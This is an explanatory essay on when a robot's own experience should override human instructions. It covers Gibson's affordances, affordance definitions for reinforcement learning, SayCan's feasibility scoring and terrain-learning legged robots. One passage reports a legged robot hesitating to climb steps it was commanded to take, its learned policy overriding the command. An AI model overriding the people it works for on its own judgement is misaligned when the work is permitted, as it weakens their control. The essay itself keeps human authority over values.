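# When an agent's own experience should override human-stated preferences

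## What agents learn by acting and what people tell them

Robots and other artificial agents learn mainly from the results of their own actions and from people, who give them orders, label their data, compare their behaviours and step in when something goes wrong. When these sources conflict, the agent's designer has to decide whether it should defer, by following the human's statement, or override, by acting on its own estimate. The problem comes up in robotics, language model training and AI safety research, where machines that disregard human correction are a central worry.

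Suppose a farmer marks a strip of tall grass as an obstacle on the map that a four-legged robot uses to plan its routes. The robot has crossed grass of the same height sixty times without failing, and the gravel path around the strip takes four minutes longer. If the software treats the mark as final, the robot takes the gravel path on every trip and nobody finds out whether the mark was right. But if the sixty crossings outweigh the mark, the robot may trample hay that the farmer was about to cut. The right choice depends on why the farmer marked the grass, which the map doesn't record.

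### Forms of human statement

A stated preference is what a person says or signals that they want, which can differ from what they would want if they knew more. One form is an order, such as to go to the shed by the gravel path, which seldom comes with a reason. Another is a human label, which is a person's judgement attached to data. A terrain label, for example, assigns a class such as "obstacle" or "path" to a region of a map or part of an image. Terrain labels often reach the robot through a cost map, which gives each patch of ground a number for how much the route planner should avoid it. That number is the same for every machine that uses the map, whatever its legs or wheels.

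In a comparison, a person watches two recordings, one of the robot walking through the grass and one of it going around, and picks the better one. The choice gives little information because it doesn't show whether the person disliked the route, the speed or the way the robot's body swayed. Demonstrations give more information, since the farmer steers the robot along a whole route and the software learns to copy it. But if the farmer keeps to gravel in ten demonstrations, the reason may be a ban on the grass or only habit.

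People correct a robot while it is moving, as when a farmer sees it turn towards the grass and presses stop. The timing shows where and when the person objected. But a person who expects a fall steps in before it can happen, so the record never shows whether the robot would have fallen. A prohibition denies permission for an action, whether or not the robot could perform it. However, people phrase warnings in the same way, and "keep off the ice" is usually a prediction about the ice.

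### Forms of experience

An agent's own experience is what it records from its actions and their results. In a legged robot, much of this comes from proprioception, the sensing of its own joint positions, forces, tilt and acceleration. The software registers a slip when a foot that should be bearing weight slides along the ground. It reads tilt from a sensor in the trunk and calculates energy use from motor torque and speed. Speed error is the difference between the commanded speed and the speed the body reached, and it grows when stems drag at the legs. Each crossing also counts as a success if the robot reaches the far side, or a failure if it falls, stalls or turns back.

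Exteroception, the sensing of surroundings at a distance by camera or laser scanner, can give a very different picture of the same grass. A laser beam reflects off whatever it hits first, which in tall grass is mostly stems, so a scan of a soft strip can look like a scan of a low wall even though the robot's legs would push through the grass easily. Engineers can use this mismatch by pairing the image of a patch of ground with the slip or speed error the robot records when it later steps there. This gives them a self-supervised signal, a training target computed from the robot's own sensor records without human labelling. Some legged robots learn about terrain this way.

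Sixty crossings without a failure are weaker evidence than they sound. If the trials were independent, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 5 per cent, and only for grass like the grass in the trials. The result doesn't cover a strip with a coil of old fence wire in it. The robot also gets no records from ground it never enters, so if it always defers to the mark, it can't collect evidence that the mark is wrong.

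### Policy, reward and value

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error. Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) describe the usual formal model, the Markov decision process, in *What can I do here?* It has a set of states (such as the robot standing at the edge of the grass) and a set of actions (such as going in or going round). The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward, r(s, a), is the number the agent is trained to maximize over time. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

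The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into actions. The value function V(s) is an estimate of how much discounted reward will follow from state s. If the agent knows the value of each state under the best policy, the best action is the one with the highest total of

r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over all the states that could come next. For the grass, the useful feature of this formula is that forecasts and wishes sit in different places. The chance of getting stuck belongs in P, which the robot can estimate by walking. A dislike of trampled hay belongs in r, and crossings do not change it. A cost map with a single number for the strip runs the two together.

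For many tasks nobody can write down a satisfactory reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chatbots, gets it from people's judgements instead. People compare pairs of behaviours, and engineers train a separate network, the reward model, to give the preferred behaviour the higher score. They then train the policy to earn high scores. A common assumption is that a person picks behaviour A over behaviour B with probability

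1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B)),

where R_A and R_B are the total rewards of the two behaviours. Equal totals make the choice a coin toss, and a wide gap makes it nearly certain. The formula has no separate term for the person's beliefs. If the farmer picks the gravel recording only because they expect the robot to get stuck in the grass next time, the reward model still learns to score the grass low, and a mistaken forecast has turned into part of the reward.

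### Affordances

The farmer's forecast is about a body the farmer does not have. The American psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun *affordance* for what an environment offers an animal, whether good or bad. In a 1977 essay quoted in *Rediscovering Affordance* (Liao, Todi and colleagues, 2022), he proposed that an affordance is a combination of the properties of a thing's substance and surfaces, "taken with reference to an animal". Similarly, an affordance for a robot is an action that a place or object makes possible for its particular body.

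In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, Gibson explains the idea using the ground under an animal's feet. A surface affords support if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, sufficiently extended and rigid. A physicist could measure all four properties in standard units, but the surface must be large enough for the animal's size and rigid enough for its weight. The surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a heavy land animal. Whether an animal can climb steps depends on the length of its legs, and a ledge that an adult can sit on is too high for a child. So nobody can identify an affordance from the terrain alone.

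Gibson argues that we can perceive what a thing affords without putting it in a class, since the same stone can serve as a missile, a paperweight or a hammer. Labeling terrain an "obstacle" puts it in a class without specifying whose way it blocks. Gibson notes that a cloth curtain affords walking through but not seeing through, while a glass wall does the reverse. Tall grass is like the curtain for a robot with strong legs, which can walk through it but not see through it. The same strip may be impassable to a small wheeled robot, so a farmer whose last machine had wheels could have had good reason to mark it as an obstacle.

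Gibson thought that a child first learns what things afford her own legs and hands and must then learn what they afford others. *Affordances*, an encyclopedia entry (Chemero, 2024), reports that people adjust their judgements when their own abilities change, and that even young children can judge what other people are able to do. But other people have bodies much like one's own, whereas a four-legged robot has unfamiliar joints and a different weight on each foot. A software update can also change what the robot is able to cross without changing how it looks, so a farmer who watched it stumble in spring has little reason to suspect that it no longer does.

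Gibson's account does not make the robot infallible either. He held that animals perceive affordances directly, from information in the light, but he allowed for a good deal of error. An animal can mistake quicksand for sand, or a covered pit for solid ground. He also describes the visual cliff, a sturdy sheet of glass extending over a drop, which the psychologists Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk used to test infants. Many crawling infants patted the glass and could feel that it was solid, but they wrongly relied on sight and would not go out on it. Touch would also reveal the covered pit, but only after the animal had fallen in. Experience of that kind is dangerous to collect, which is a fair reason to heed someone who knows where the pits are.

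Some later researchers reject direct perception. Liao and Holz (2025), in *Redefining Affordance via Computational Rationality*, separate what is physically feasible for an actor from what the actor infers to be feasible. The actor infers this by matching the features of a scene against past cases or by imagining the movement, and the inference can be wrong. Designers use "false affordance" for an action that seems possible but isn't, and "hidden affordance" for one that is possible but goes unnoticed. If the robot can cross the grass, the farmer's mark records a hidden affordance, while a mark showing thin ice as a path would record a false one.

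This is the more useful of the two views here because it treats the farmer's judgement and the robot's estimate alike, as inferences from limited evidence that can improve. Liao and colleagues use stairs as an example. Engineers can train a network on pictures that people have labelled "climbable" or "not climbable", but if someone then fails to climb a particular flight, that failure should change the judgement. Similarly, if the robot crosses the grass successfully, the label on the grass should change, at least insofar as it is a claim about what the robot can do.

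### What a dispute can be about

The label is often more than that. A conflict between the farmer's mark and the robot's record may be about what the robot can do, how the world is, or what people want or permit. The evidence for these comes from different sources.

The robot's sixty crossings are better evidence of whether its legs can push through these stems than the opinion of someone who has mostly driven tractors. But they don't show what the strip is like today, because the farmer may have dug a drainage ditch through it since the last crossing. They also don't show what people want. Gibson insisted that an affordance does not change with the needs of the observer, so a postbox affords letter-posting even to someone who has no letter. Khetarpal and colleagues define affordances mathematically and draw the same distinction, with the example of a coffee machine that affords making coffee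 even to an agent that ought to be going to bed. Other people's interests can also make a possible action a bad one. Liao and Holz observe that people can easily tap a stranger on the head but refrain because they expect it to go badly.

What a person wants can also differ from what is permitted. The farmer may not care about the grass while a conservation rule protects the birds that nest in it, or may allow the robot in but prefer that it keep out. Gibson's theory is of limited help here because it mostly covers benefits and injuries to the animal that perceives them, whereas a robot in a hayfield can do damage that falls entirely on somebody else.

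### One statement, a belief and a wish

"Keep off the tall grass" may therefore combine a wish, "do not get stuck", with a belief, "you would get stuck there". Suppose that a stuck robot loses thirty minutes waiting for someone to walk out and free it, and that the farmer expects this on every second trip. The expected loss is then fifteen minutes per trip, while the short cut saves only four, so the instruction is sensible. But in the robot's record the failure rate is below 5 per cent, so the expected loss is less than a minute and a half. The robot could then serve the farmer's wish better by crossing the grass than by following the instruction.

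The robot learned the probability of getting stuck from its crossings, but the farmer still decides how bad getting stuck is, and the thirty-minute figure was the farmer's. Suppose the robot is carrying medicine for a sick animal, and the farmer considers a failed delivery as bad as a two-hour delay. A 5 per cent risk then equals an expected delay of six minutes, and the gravel path is the better choice again, even though the record of sixty crossings hasn't changed. If the farmer wants the hay left standing, the chance of getting stuck is irrelevant to the objection. A useful check is to ask whether the farmer would still object if they knew that the robot would get across. If they would, more crossings won't resolve the objection.

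This separation of belief from wish is a working distinction to be tested against real cases, and it is not always clean. "Do not get stuck" itself rests on a belief that a stuck robot means a late delivery, and a person who gives an instruction may never have sorted out which part is belief and which is wish. Some researchers hold that an agent can learn wishes from consequences too, and propose more broadly that rewards from experience replace much of the current reliance on human judgement. A robot that tramples the hay and then meets an angry farmer does learn something about what the farmer wants, but it learns this from another human statement, and only after it has flattened the hay.

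## A kitchen robot that checks instructions against its own ability

Designers need a definition of "can do" that software can apply before a robot's record can correct a person's belief about what the robot can do. Gibson's account of affordances sets no failure rate above which an action counts as impossible. Khetarpal and colleagues offer a definition with such a limit for reinforcement learning agents. SayCan, a kitchen robot system from 2022, applied a similar idea by ranking each possible next step on both its usefulness and the robot's chance of completing it.

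### Affordances in a Markov decision process

The definition starts from an *intent*, the result that an action is supposed to have. In a grid of squares, the intent of "move left" is to end up one square further left. Formally, the intent I_a(s) is a probability distribution over the states that action a should lead to from state s. The action satisfies its intent to degree ε if

d(I_a(s), P(· | s, a)) ≤ ε,

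where P(· | s, a) gives the real probabilities of the next states. The distance d is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, so it runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. The affordance is the set of all pairs of a state and an action that pass this test.

Suppose "move left" works nine times in ten and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The intent assigns the left-hand square a probability of 1, but the actual probability is 0.9, so the distance is 0.1. The move counts as possible if the designer sets ε at 0.2, but not at 0.05. An agent next to the left wall can never move left, so the distance there is 1 and the move doesn't count as possible at any ε below 1.

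A planner can then skip every pair outside the set. Khetarpal and colleagues timed this on grids from 7 to 25 squares wide, where actions failed half the time, and planning was much faster with the set than without it on grids wider than about 15 squares. They also proved a limit on what an agent loses if it plans as though every action had its intended result. Compared with the best possible policy, the loss in value is at most

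2εγR_max / (1 − γ)²,

where R_max is the largest reward for a single step and ε is now the largest total error in the next-state probabilities for any pair. With γ at 0.9 this comes to 180εR_max, while no policy can earn more than 10R_max in total. An error of 0.01 could therefore cost up to 18 per cent of that maximum, and above about 0.056 the guarantee is empty. So the result is reassuring only for very reliable actions.

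Another theorem covers agents that have to estimate the transition probabilities from n samples of experience, and do so only for pairs in the set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

(2R_max / (1 − γ)²) × (2γε + √(log(2|AF||Π| / δ) / 2n)).

Here |AF| is the number of pairs in the set, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be best if the agent keeps to those pairs. A smaller set lowers both numbers, so the agent needs less data to plan well. But if the set leaves out an action that works, the planner treats it as impossible and misses any route that depends on it. In a 19-by-19 maze, medium-sized sets gave the best plans when the agent had only 25 to 200 short runs to learn from. With more data, larger sets did better.

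The agent can also learn the set from its own moves, by training a classifier to predict whether an action will achieve its intent. Khetarpal and colleagues tried this in a box divided by a wall. They used the classifier to choose the training moves for a transition model, a network that predicts the next state. All five models trained this way made reasonable predictions for a leftward move longer than any in training, compared with one of the five trained on every move. The classifier ruled out an equally long move into the wall, but some of the models trained on every move predicted that the agent would go straight through.

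Learning the set leaves the reward function unchanged, but somebody still has to supply the intents, and Khetarpal and colleagues wrote theirs by hand.

### Usefulness multiplied by feasibility

A language model's plan for cleaning up a spilled drink can be sensible but require a vacuum cleaner the robot doesn't have. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022), which introduced SayCan, dealt with this by giving the model a fixed set of skills to choose from. The robot had a wheeled base, one arm and a two-fingered gripper. The team defined 551 skills, such as "pick up the sponge" and "go to the table", and used the more reliable ones. Each skill had a short description, a policy and an estimate of its chance of success.

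Instead of writing a plan freely, the language model (Google's PaLM) calculates how probable each description is as the next step in answer to the instruction. The planner multiplies this by the chance of success and picks the skill with the highest

p(c_π | s, ℓ_π) × p(ℓ_π | i).

Here i is the instruction, s is the current state, ℓ_π is the description of skill π, and c_π is the event that the skill succeeds. The method assumes that a failed skill makes no progress and that a successful one makes progress with a probability equal to the language score. Under these assumptions, the product is proportional to the chance that trying the skill now will advance the instruction. After the robot runs the chosen skill, the software adds the skill's description to the prompt and scores the menu again, repeating until "done" scores highest.

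The chance of success comes from a value function. If an attempt earns a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discounting, the expected reward from a state equals the probability of success from that state.

Suppose somebody has spilled a drink and asks for something to clean it up, while the robot is at a table with no sponge in view. The numbers here are invented:

| Skill | Usefulness | Feasibility | Product |
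|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Pick up the coke can | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.048 |
| Done | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.004 |

Picking up the sponge is the most relevant step, but the robot can't do it yet, so another step scores higher. Once the robot has driven to the counter and can see the sponge, the feasibility of picking it up might rise to 0.85, and that step would then score highest.

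The feasibility scores depended less on the robot's own experience than the formula suggests. Ahn and colleagues used a simulator to train the value function for picking things up, then adjusted its output by hand so that 0.2 or less counted as impossible and 0.5 or more as certain. For driving they used a score based on distance, and they fixed "put down" at 1.0 and "done" at 0.1. The arm's grasping policy came mainly from copying 68,000 demonstrations in which people steered the robot, so the value function estimated the odds of success for a different policy from the one that moved the arm.

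### Results in two kitchens

The team tested the robot on 101 instructions in an office kitchen and in a mock-up of it where the robot had trained. The instructions required anywhere from one skill to more than ten in a row. Three people judged whether each plan was correct and whether the robot carried it out, and the majority decided. In the mock kitchen, the robot planned 84 per cent of the instructions correctly and completed 74 per cent. In the real kitchen, it planned 81 per cent correctly and completed 60 per cent.

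When the team removed the value function and chose the skill with the highest language score, correct plans in the mock kitchen fell from 84 to 67 per cent. On these figures, affordances halve the errors, from 33 to 16 per cent, rather than nearly doubling performance, as the paper's introduction says. The gain is smaller still over a version in which the language model wrote its own plan and the software matched each step to the nearest skill. That version's plans were correct 74 per cent of the time.

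The value function helped most with 11 instructions that depended on the starting situation, such as putting a can on the counter when the robot might already be holding it. SayCan planned seven of these correctly with the value function and two without it. It made no difference to instructions that already spelled out the steps, where both versions scored 93 per cent. PaLM worked only from text, so the value function was also its only source of information about the room. Much of the benefit may have come from knowing where things were, which a current model could get from a camera image. The experiment doesn't separate this from the benefit of knowing the robot's abilities.

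Ahn and colleagues attributed 65 per cent of the errors to the language model and 35 per cent to the feasibility scores. The system handled requests with a negation especially poorly, such as a request for a snack that isn't an apple. Prompting the model to explain the request before choosing a skill helped with these.

### Feasible but unwanted

Because the two scores are multiplied, a score near zero on either one rules out a skill. But the feasibility score doesn't measure whether anyone wants the step. If the user reserves the sponge on the counter for the fish tank, it's no harder to grasp, so its feasibility stays at 0.85. Only the language score can reflect the user's objection, and only if somebody has mentioned the fish tank.

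Multiplying the two scores can also let ease outweigh a preference. Suppose a user who has just exercised asks for a drink, and the language model gives water 0.6 and soda 0.3. If the robot succeeds in grasping the water bottle 30 per cent of the time and the soda can 90 per cent of the time, water scores 0.18 and soda 0.27, so the robot brings soda without comment. Some users would be happy with that, but others would rather have it try the bottle twice, or say that it can't manage the bottle and let them choose. The formula can't distinguish between these users because the language score measures how likely a step is to be the right one, not how much worse the alternative would be.

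Engineers also choose how to balance the two scores. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) also multiplies a usefulness score by a feasibility score, and reports that the raw language scores had a winner-takes-all effect, in which the planner passed over highly feasible skills because their language scores were marginally lower. The language scores were therefore damped with a coefficient of 0.3. If that coefficient works as an exponent, as is usual, a ninefold lead in usefulness shrinks to slightly less than twofold. This makes the planner more practical but gives the instruction less weight.

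A more direct remedy is to add a separate term for things that people care about. *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection* (2026) scores robot plans on feasibility and subtracts a penalty for endangering fragile objects. The test covered 15 scenes, with plans from one model that already reached the goal every time. The safety score rose from 0.87 to 0.93, entirely because of one scene, where the penalty changed the choice from the plan that matched the goal exactly to one with a sturdier object. The plans were checked symbolically and no robot moved, so this is weak evidence that the penalty matters in practice. It does show that a plan's score can include such a concern, provided that someone has said which objects are fragile.

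### When the feasibility score is wrong

Ahn and colleagues later added skills for opening, closing and filling drawers. Instead of a learned value function, they used a rule that rated every drawer skill as possible when the robot was next to the drawer. SayCan planned all 21 drawer requests correctly but completed only 33 per cent. It failed mostly because the robot didn't open the drawer wide enough or close it fully, although the rule had rated these skills as possible every time.

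A learned score can make the same mistake in conditions that its training didn't cover. SayCan's planning success was 3 percentage points lower in the real kitchen than in the mock one, while its execution success was 14 points lower. In the real kitchen, the robot planned correctly for 93 per cent of the instructions that spelled out the steps, but completed 47 per cent of them. The scores evidently gave little warning of the extra failures, although an accurate low score would have changed the plan only if a better step had been available.

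SayCan also added each skill to the prompt after running it, and Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that it couldn't easily react when a skill failed despite a high estimated value. If the estimate is too low, the error is harder to notice because the planner never picks the skill. The farmer's mark on the grass causes the same problem, but here the mistaken label comes from the robot's own training.

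More recent systems have similar trouble with hard cases. Many now use a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a text command directly into movements. *V-VLAPS* (Ren, Salamatian and colleagues, 2026) trained a small value network on recorded runs of such a model and used it to guide a search over possible actions. Across five sets of simulated tasks, the search did about as well overall as without the value network. In many of the hardest failures, the predicted values were too close together to help much.

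A filter is also limited by the options it is given. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tests a robot policy that proposes eight candidate actions. A world model, a network that predicts what each action would lead to, helps pick the best one. On an assembly task from the training set, this raised successes from 5 to 15 out of 20. On a handle-pulling task left out of training, the robot failed all 20 times, even when a simulator replaced the world model and predicted outcomes accurately, because the policy proposed no good actions.

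### Planners in 2025 and 2026

Some current planners still filter proposed actions by a learned estimate of whether the robot can carry them out. *τ₀-VLA* (Cai, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system by Park and colleagues that learns from successful and failed demonstrations how likely each step is to work, and drops unlikely branches of a plan before the robot moves. *LLM-GROP* (2025) estimates from camera images whether a mobile robot can carry out a manipulation. *Evidence-Gated Task and Motion Planning with Vision-Language Models* (Tanaka, Stephenson and colleagues, 2026) adds an option that SayCan lacked. The robot first gathers visual evidence, and the planner then goes ahead, looks further or stops because a required object is missing.

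But most planners built on vision-language models, which take both images and text, still lack explicit checks of the robot's ability when requests are vague, according to *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (2026). For its comparison with SayCan, *Unlocking Generalization for Robotics via Modularity and Scale* (2025) rebuilds the system with GPT-4 and disables the check by setting the feasibility of both picking and placing to 1, so the language model decides alone.

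In a larger change, engineers now often put the robot's track record into the planner's prompt as text. *Learning Affordances at Inference-Time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Shah, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a single model to plan a task and then judge each step from images taken before and after it. The model's notes on what had failed, and why, went into the prompt for the next attempt. After one trial, the model noted that a green sponge was too wide for the gripper and adjusted its plan. Success on three tabletop tasks rose over five attempts, while a planner without feedback almost never completed a task.

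This method lets the system use experience to correct a belief within minutes and without retraining, but the next plan depends on how the model interprets the images. Shah and colleagues found that the system sometimes attributed a failure to the wording of a command when the actual cause was poor control of the arm. It also tended to keep returning to a step that had worked once by luck, such as balancing one can on another, even after that step had failed several times.

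A longer record seems to help. In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) gave a planner a short summary of what the robot had managed in ten earlier runs of the same task. Success on long simulated tasks rose from 52.4 to 60.0 per cent, whereas a summary of the current run alone didn't improve it. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) similarly gives the model that proposes practice tasks a history of failures and a list of objects the robot can't pick up reliably.

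Engineers have also moved some checks from before an action to during it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that geometric checks before a movement can't capture grip force or slippage, so the robot needs evidence that the object has lifted before it continues the plan. In *CycleVLA* (2026), a vision-language model forecasts success when a step is about 90 per cent complete, and sends the robot back if the images clearly show that the step will fail. These checks address SayCan's tendency to carry on after a failure, but they can also be wrong. Hu and colleagues found that a success detector could be wrong 10 per cent of the time without harm, but that more frequent false reports of success made the planner move on too early and sharply reduced performance.

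Other new planners no longer separate usefulness from feasibility. In Cai and colleagues' system, a world model generates an image of how the scene should look after each proposed step, and a value model grades the step from "clearly wrong" to "clearly correct". In one test, the planner had to sort four books by height through a series of swaps. From arrangements that weren't in the training data, it chose the correct next step 74 per cent of the time with this search and 50 per cent without it. But the value model learned its grades by comparing proposals with the correct next step, and the world model learned from images of the start and end of each step, so it probably tends to predict that the arm will succeed. A low grade therefore doesn't show whether the robot can't do the step or the step is wrong for the task, and engineers couldn't use it to tell users they were mistaken about the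 robot.

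## Legged robots that learn terrain by walking on it

A kitchen robot can check a feasibility score only by trying the skill, but a walking robot tests the ground with every step. Researchers have used this feedback in two ways on ANYmal, a four-legged robot from the Swiss company ANYbotics. A walking controller from 2022 uses touch to correct the robot's map of the ground under it. Wild Visual Navigation, published in versions from 2023 to 2025, uses the robot's speed to train a camera system to recognize which ground further ahead the robot can cross.

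### Touch against the map

The walking controller relies on an elevation map, a grid of ground heights that software builds from laser or depth-camera readings. These maps are often wrong outdoors. Snow reflects so much light and has so little texture that stereo cameras may return no depth at all. In deep snow or soft vegetation, the map shows the top surface even though the feet sink below it. An overhanging branch appears as a tall obstacle because each cell can hold only one height. Slipping feet also throw off the robot's estimate of its position, so new readings end up in the wrong cells.

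Many earlier controllers avoided these errors by ignoring the map outdoors and relying on touch. This is dependable but slow, because the robot has to hit a step before it lifts its foot higher. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) developed a controller that plans steps from the map when the map is good and otherwise falls back on touch.

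They trained the controller entirely in simulation. They first used reinforcement learning to train a teacher network that had access to the exact shape of the ground, the friction under the feet, the contact forces and any pushes on the body. They rewarded it for moving at the commanded velocity and penalized it for slipping, knocking its legs against things and moving jerkily. A real robot's sensors don't measure all the quantities the teacher needed, so they trained a second network, the student, to copy the teacher's actions using only proprioception and a faulty elevation map. The map had ordinary errors in 60 per cent of the training episodes. In 30 per cent it had large height offsets, to imitate soft ground or a drifting position estimate, and in 10 per cent the errors were so large that the map was useless. The student also had to reconstruct the true terrain from its own internal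 estimate.

The student is a recurrent network, which means that it carries a memory, h, from one moment to the next. At each time step t it calculates

b′_t, h_{t+1} = RNN(o_t, l_t, h_t)

α = σ(g_a(b′_t))

b_t = g_b(b′_t) + α ⊙ l_t.

Here o_t is the proprioception, l_t is a compressed version of the map heights around the feet, and b′_t is a provisional estimate of the situation. The small networks g_a and g_b process this estimate, and σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, giving the gate α. The gate multiplies the map features one by one (⊙), so a value near 1 lets a feature through and a value near 0 blocks it. The final estimate b_t, which Miki and colleagues call the belief state, determines the robot's next movement. The map still has some influence when the gate is closed, because it also feeds into b′_t.

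A bad map tended to make the student's action differ from the teacher's, and training penalized every such difference. The student had no engineer-written rule for when to distrust the map, but it could reduce the penalty by learning which patterns of contact accompany a bad one.

### Foam, stairs and a mountain

The team tested the controller on misleading terrain by placing a foam block in the robot's path. The sensors registered the block as solid, and the robot prepared to step onto it. When the foot sank in, the controller lowered its estimate of the ground height and kept it low after the foot left the foam. The sensors largely missed a block of clear acrylic, so the robot walked as if on flat ground until it hit the block, then raised its estimate and changed its gait. With its sensors covered, the robot bumped into the first stair, adjusted and climbed. On the way down it landed hard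 on its front feet but kept its balance.

The map still made a large difference when it was accurate. In ten trials at each height, a controller that used touch alone began to fail often at steps of 20 centimetres, while the new controller reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 centimetres. The new controller also walked twice as fast on flat ground, at 1.2 metres per second. The robot then walked a 2.2-kilometre loop of the Etzel, a Swiss mountain, with 120 metres of climbing and slopes of up to 38 per cent. It finished without falling in 78 minutes, close to the 76 that a hiking planner suggests for people. People stepped in only to reattach a shoe that had come off and to change the batteries.

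In the foam test, the robot uses touch to correct its own map, not a person's claim that the foam is solid. The test still shows that an agent can learn which of two sources to trust, and can change that trust from moment to moment. But the student could learn this only because the simulator held the true height of every patch of ground. There is no comparable record of what people want, such as whether the farmer minds losing the hay.

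The step trials came closer to a conflict between the robot's experience and a person's instructions. The robot hesitated to walk forward at steps higher than 32 centimetres, although it was still being commanded to. According to Miki and colleagues, the policy had learned that such steps were at or beyond the robot's limits and likely to be penalised. Experience from simulation therefore overrode the command, at least for a while, although nobody had programmed the robot to refuse.

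The network's weights stayed fixed after simulation, so the robot learned nothing lasting on the mountain. What it learns from stepping on a foam block lasts only as long as its recurrent memory. Touch can also come too late to help. The sensors can't see the ground beyond a cliff edge, and the policy treats the unseen area as more of the same surface, so the robot might step off. Miki and colleagues suggest that a future version could estimate its uncertainty and probe doubtful ground with a foot.

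### Labelling camera images by speed

To avoid a bog, a robot has to recognize it from a distance. Engineers have often trained a network to sort the pixels of an image into classes such as tree, bush and grass, then given each class a score for how hard it is to cross. Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Traversability Estimation for Wild Visual Navigation*, object that these classes don't correspond to what a particular robot can do, and that the scores can be arbitrary. People also have to label many images, and the resulting classifier may not work well elsewhere.

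Their system, Wild Visual Navigation, replaces the classes with a score for traversability, which is how well a given robot can cross a given piece of ground. It takes the score from the robot's speed error, which it squares:

v_error = ½ [(v̄_x − v_x)² + (v̄_y − v_y)²].

The terms v̄_x and v̄_y are the commanded forward and sideways velocities, and v_x and v_y are the robot's own estimates of its motion. After smoothing out the noise, the software converts the error into a score between 0 (impassable) and 1 (fully passable):

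τ = 1 / (1 + e^{k(v_error − v_thr)}).

An error equal to v_thr gives a score of 0.5, and k determines how sharply the score falls around that point. In an invented example, v_thr is 0.1, k is 30 and the command is to walk straight ahead at 1 metre per second. If the robot reaches 0.9 metres per second, the error is 0.005 and the ground scores 0.95. At 0.5 metres per second the score is 0.32, and at 0.2 it is almost zero. Engineers choose both settings for each type of robot, so people still decide how much slowing down counts as difficulty.

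The software pairs these scores with images by recording the robot's recent track and projecting it onto images taken a few seconds earlier. Each image then has a strip of pixels with self-supervised scores.

The system uses DINO, a vision network that other researchers had trained on a large image collection without human labels, because learning from raw pixels would take far too long in the field. DINO describes each part of an image with a list of 384 numbers, and parts with similar content tend to get similar lists. The software divides the image into about 100 segments and averages the lists within each one. A small network with two hidden layers then learns to predict a segment's score from its average. Since each image supplies about 100 training examples, a short walk produces a lot of data.

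### Ground the robot has never visited

Most segments in an image show trees, sky or ground the robot hasn't walked on. If the software ignored these segments, the network would train almost entirely on successes and could learn to classify everything as passable. But if it marked them all as impassable, the network would learn to reject grass just beyond the robot's track. Frey and colleagues therefore estimated how closely each unvisited segment resembles ground the robot has crossed.

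They trained another small network to compress the description of each visited segment and then reconstruct it. The network gets good at reconstructing the kinds of ground it has practised on and remains bad at everything else. A low reconstruction error therefore suggests familiar ground, and the software turns it into a confidence c close to 1. A tree trunk produces a high error and a confidence close to 0. The training objective is to minimize

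Σ_visited (f_n − τ_n)² + Σ_unvisited (1 − c_n) f_n²,

where f_n is the predicted score for segment n. On visited ground the prediction should match the measured score. On unvisited ground it should be zero, but this only carries weight if the ground looks unfamiliar. Suppose the network predicts 0.8 for two unvisited segments. If one is grass like the grass on the track, with a confidence of 0.95, the penalty is 0.032. If the other is a tree trunk with a confidence of 0.05, the penalty is 0.608, or 19 times as much.

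In tests on recorded data, this weighting improved accuracy by about 5 per cent over treating all unvisited ground as impassable. Adjusting the cut-off between passable and impassable during training added about 7 per cent. As a precaution, the system still treats ground that is both unvisited and unfamiliar as impassable, so a robot that has never been near tall grass would at first classify it the same way the farmer's map does.

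### Two minutes of driving

The robot trains the network while it walks. In a park in Oxford, an operator steered the robot by remote control over grass and dirt. The network's predictions were very poor after 21 seconds and nine training steps, but after two minutes and 800 steps it correctly classified the dirt as passable and a tree as impassable.

In *Wild visual navigation*, Mattamala and Frey (2025) report on an extended version of the system and its field trials. In Wytham Woods, near Oxford, they compared it with two methods that judge terrain from the elevation map alone, one using fixed rules about height and slope and the other using a learned model. High grass appeared in the map as a cluster of spikes, which both methods classed as impassable. Wild Visual Navigation classed the same grass as passable, and the operator had already shown that the robot could walk through it. This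 resembles the dispute over the farmer's strip, with geometric software in the farmer's place. However, the comparison consists of maps of one patch of woodland, with no score or error count.

A separate trial tested whether the predictions were good enough to steer by. After the operator drove the robot through dirt and grass for two minutes, it reached all eight goals by itself, even though the operator had deliberately placed them behind trees. During a walk through a research institute in Germany, the geometric map marked windows and closed glass doors as passable, while the camera system correctly marked them as impassable. A purely geometric map can therefore mistake passable things for obstacles and obstacles for open space, as with Gibson's curtain and glass wall.

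Robots seem to need to learn terrain on site. Frey and colleagues recorded data on a hillside, in a forest and in a grassland on the same day, within a few kilometres of each other. Models trained and tested at the same site were 78 to 82 per cent accurate. The forest model's accuracy fell to 76 per cent at both other sites, and the grassland model's fell to 73 per cent in the forest, though the hillside model did well at all three sites.

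These accuracy figures measure agreement with a person. The team marked ground in the test images as passable or impassable according to an expert robot operator's intuition, partly because an expert could take subtle risks and preferences into account. If the model and the expert disagree about a clump of bushes, that counts as an error by the model. Some of the remaining 20 per cent may be cases in which the expert underestimated the robot, but the test cannot detect them.

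### The driver's choices

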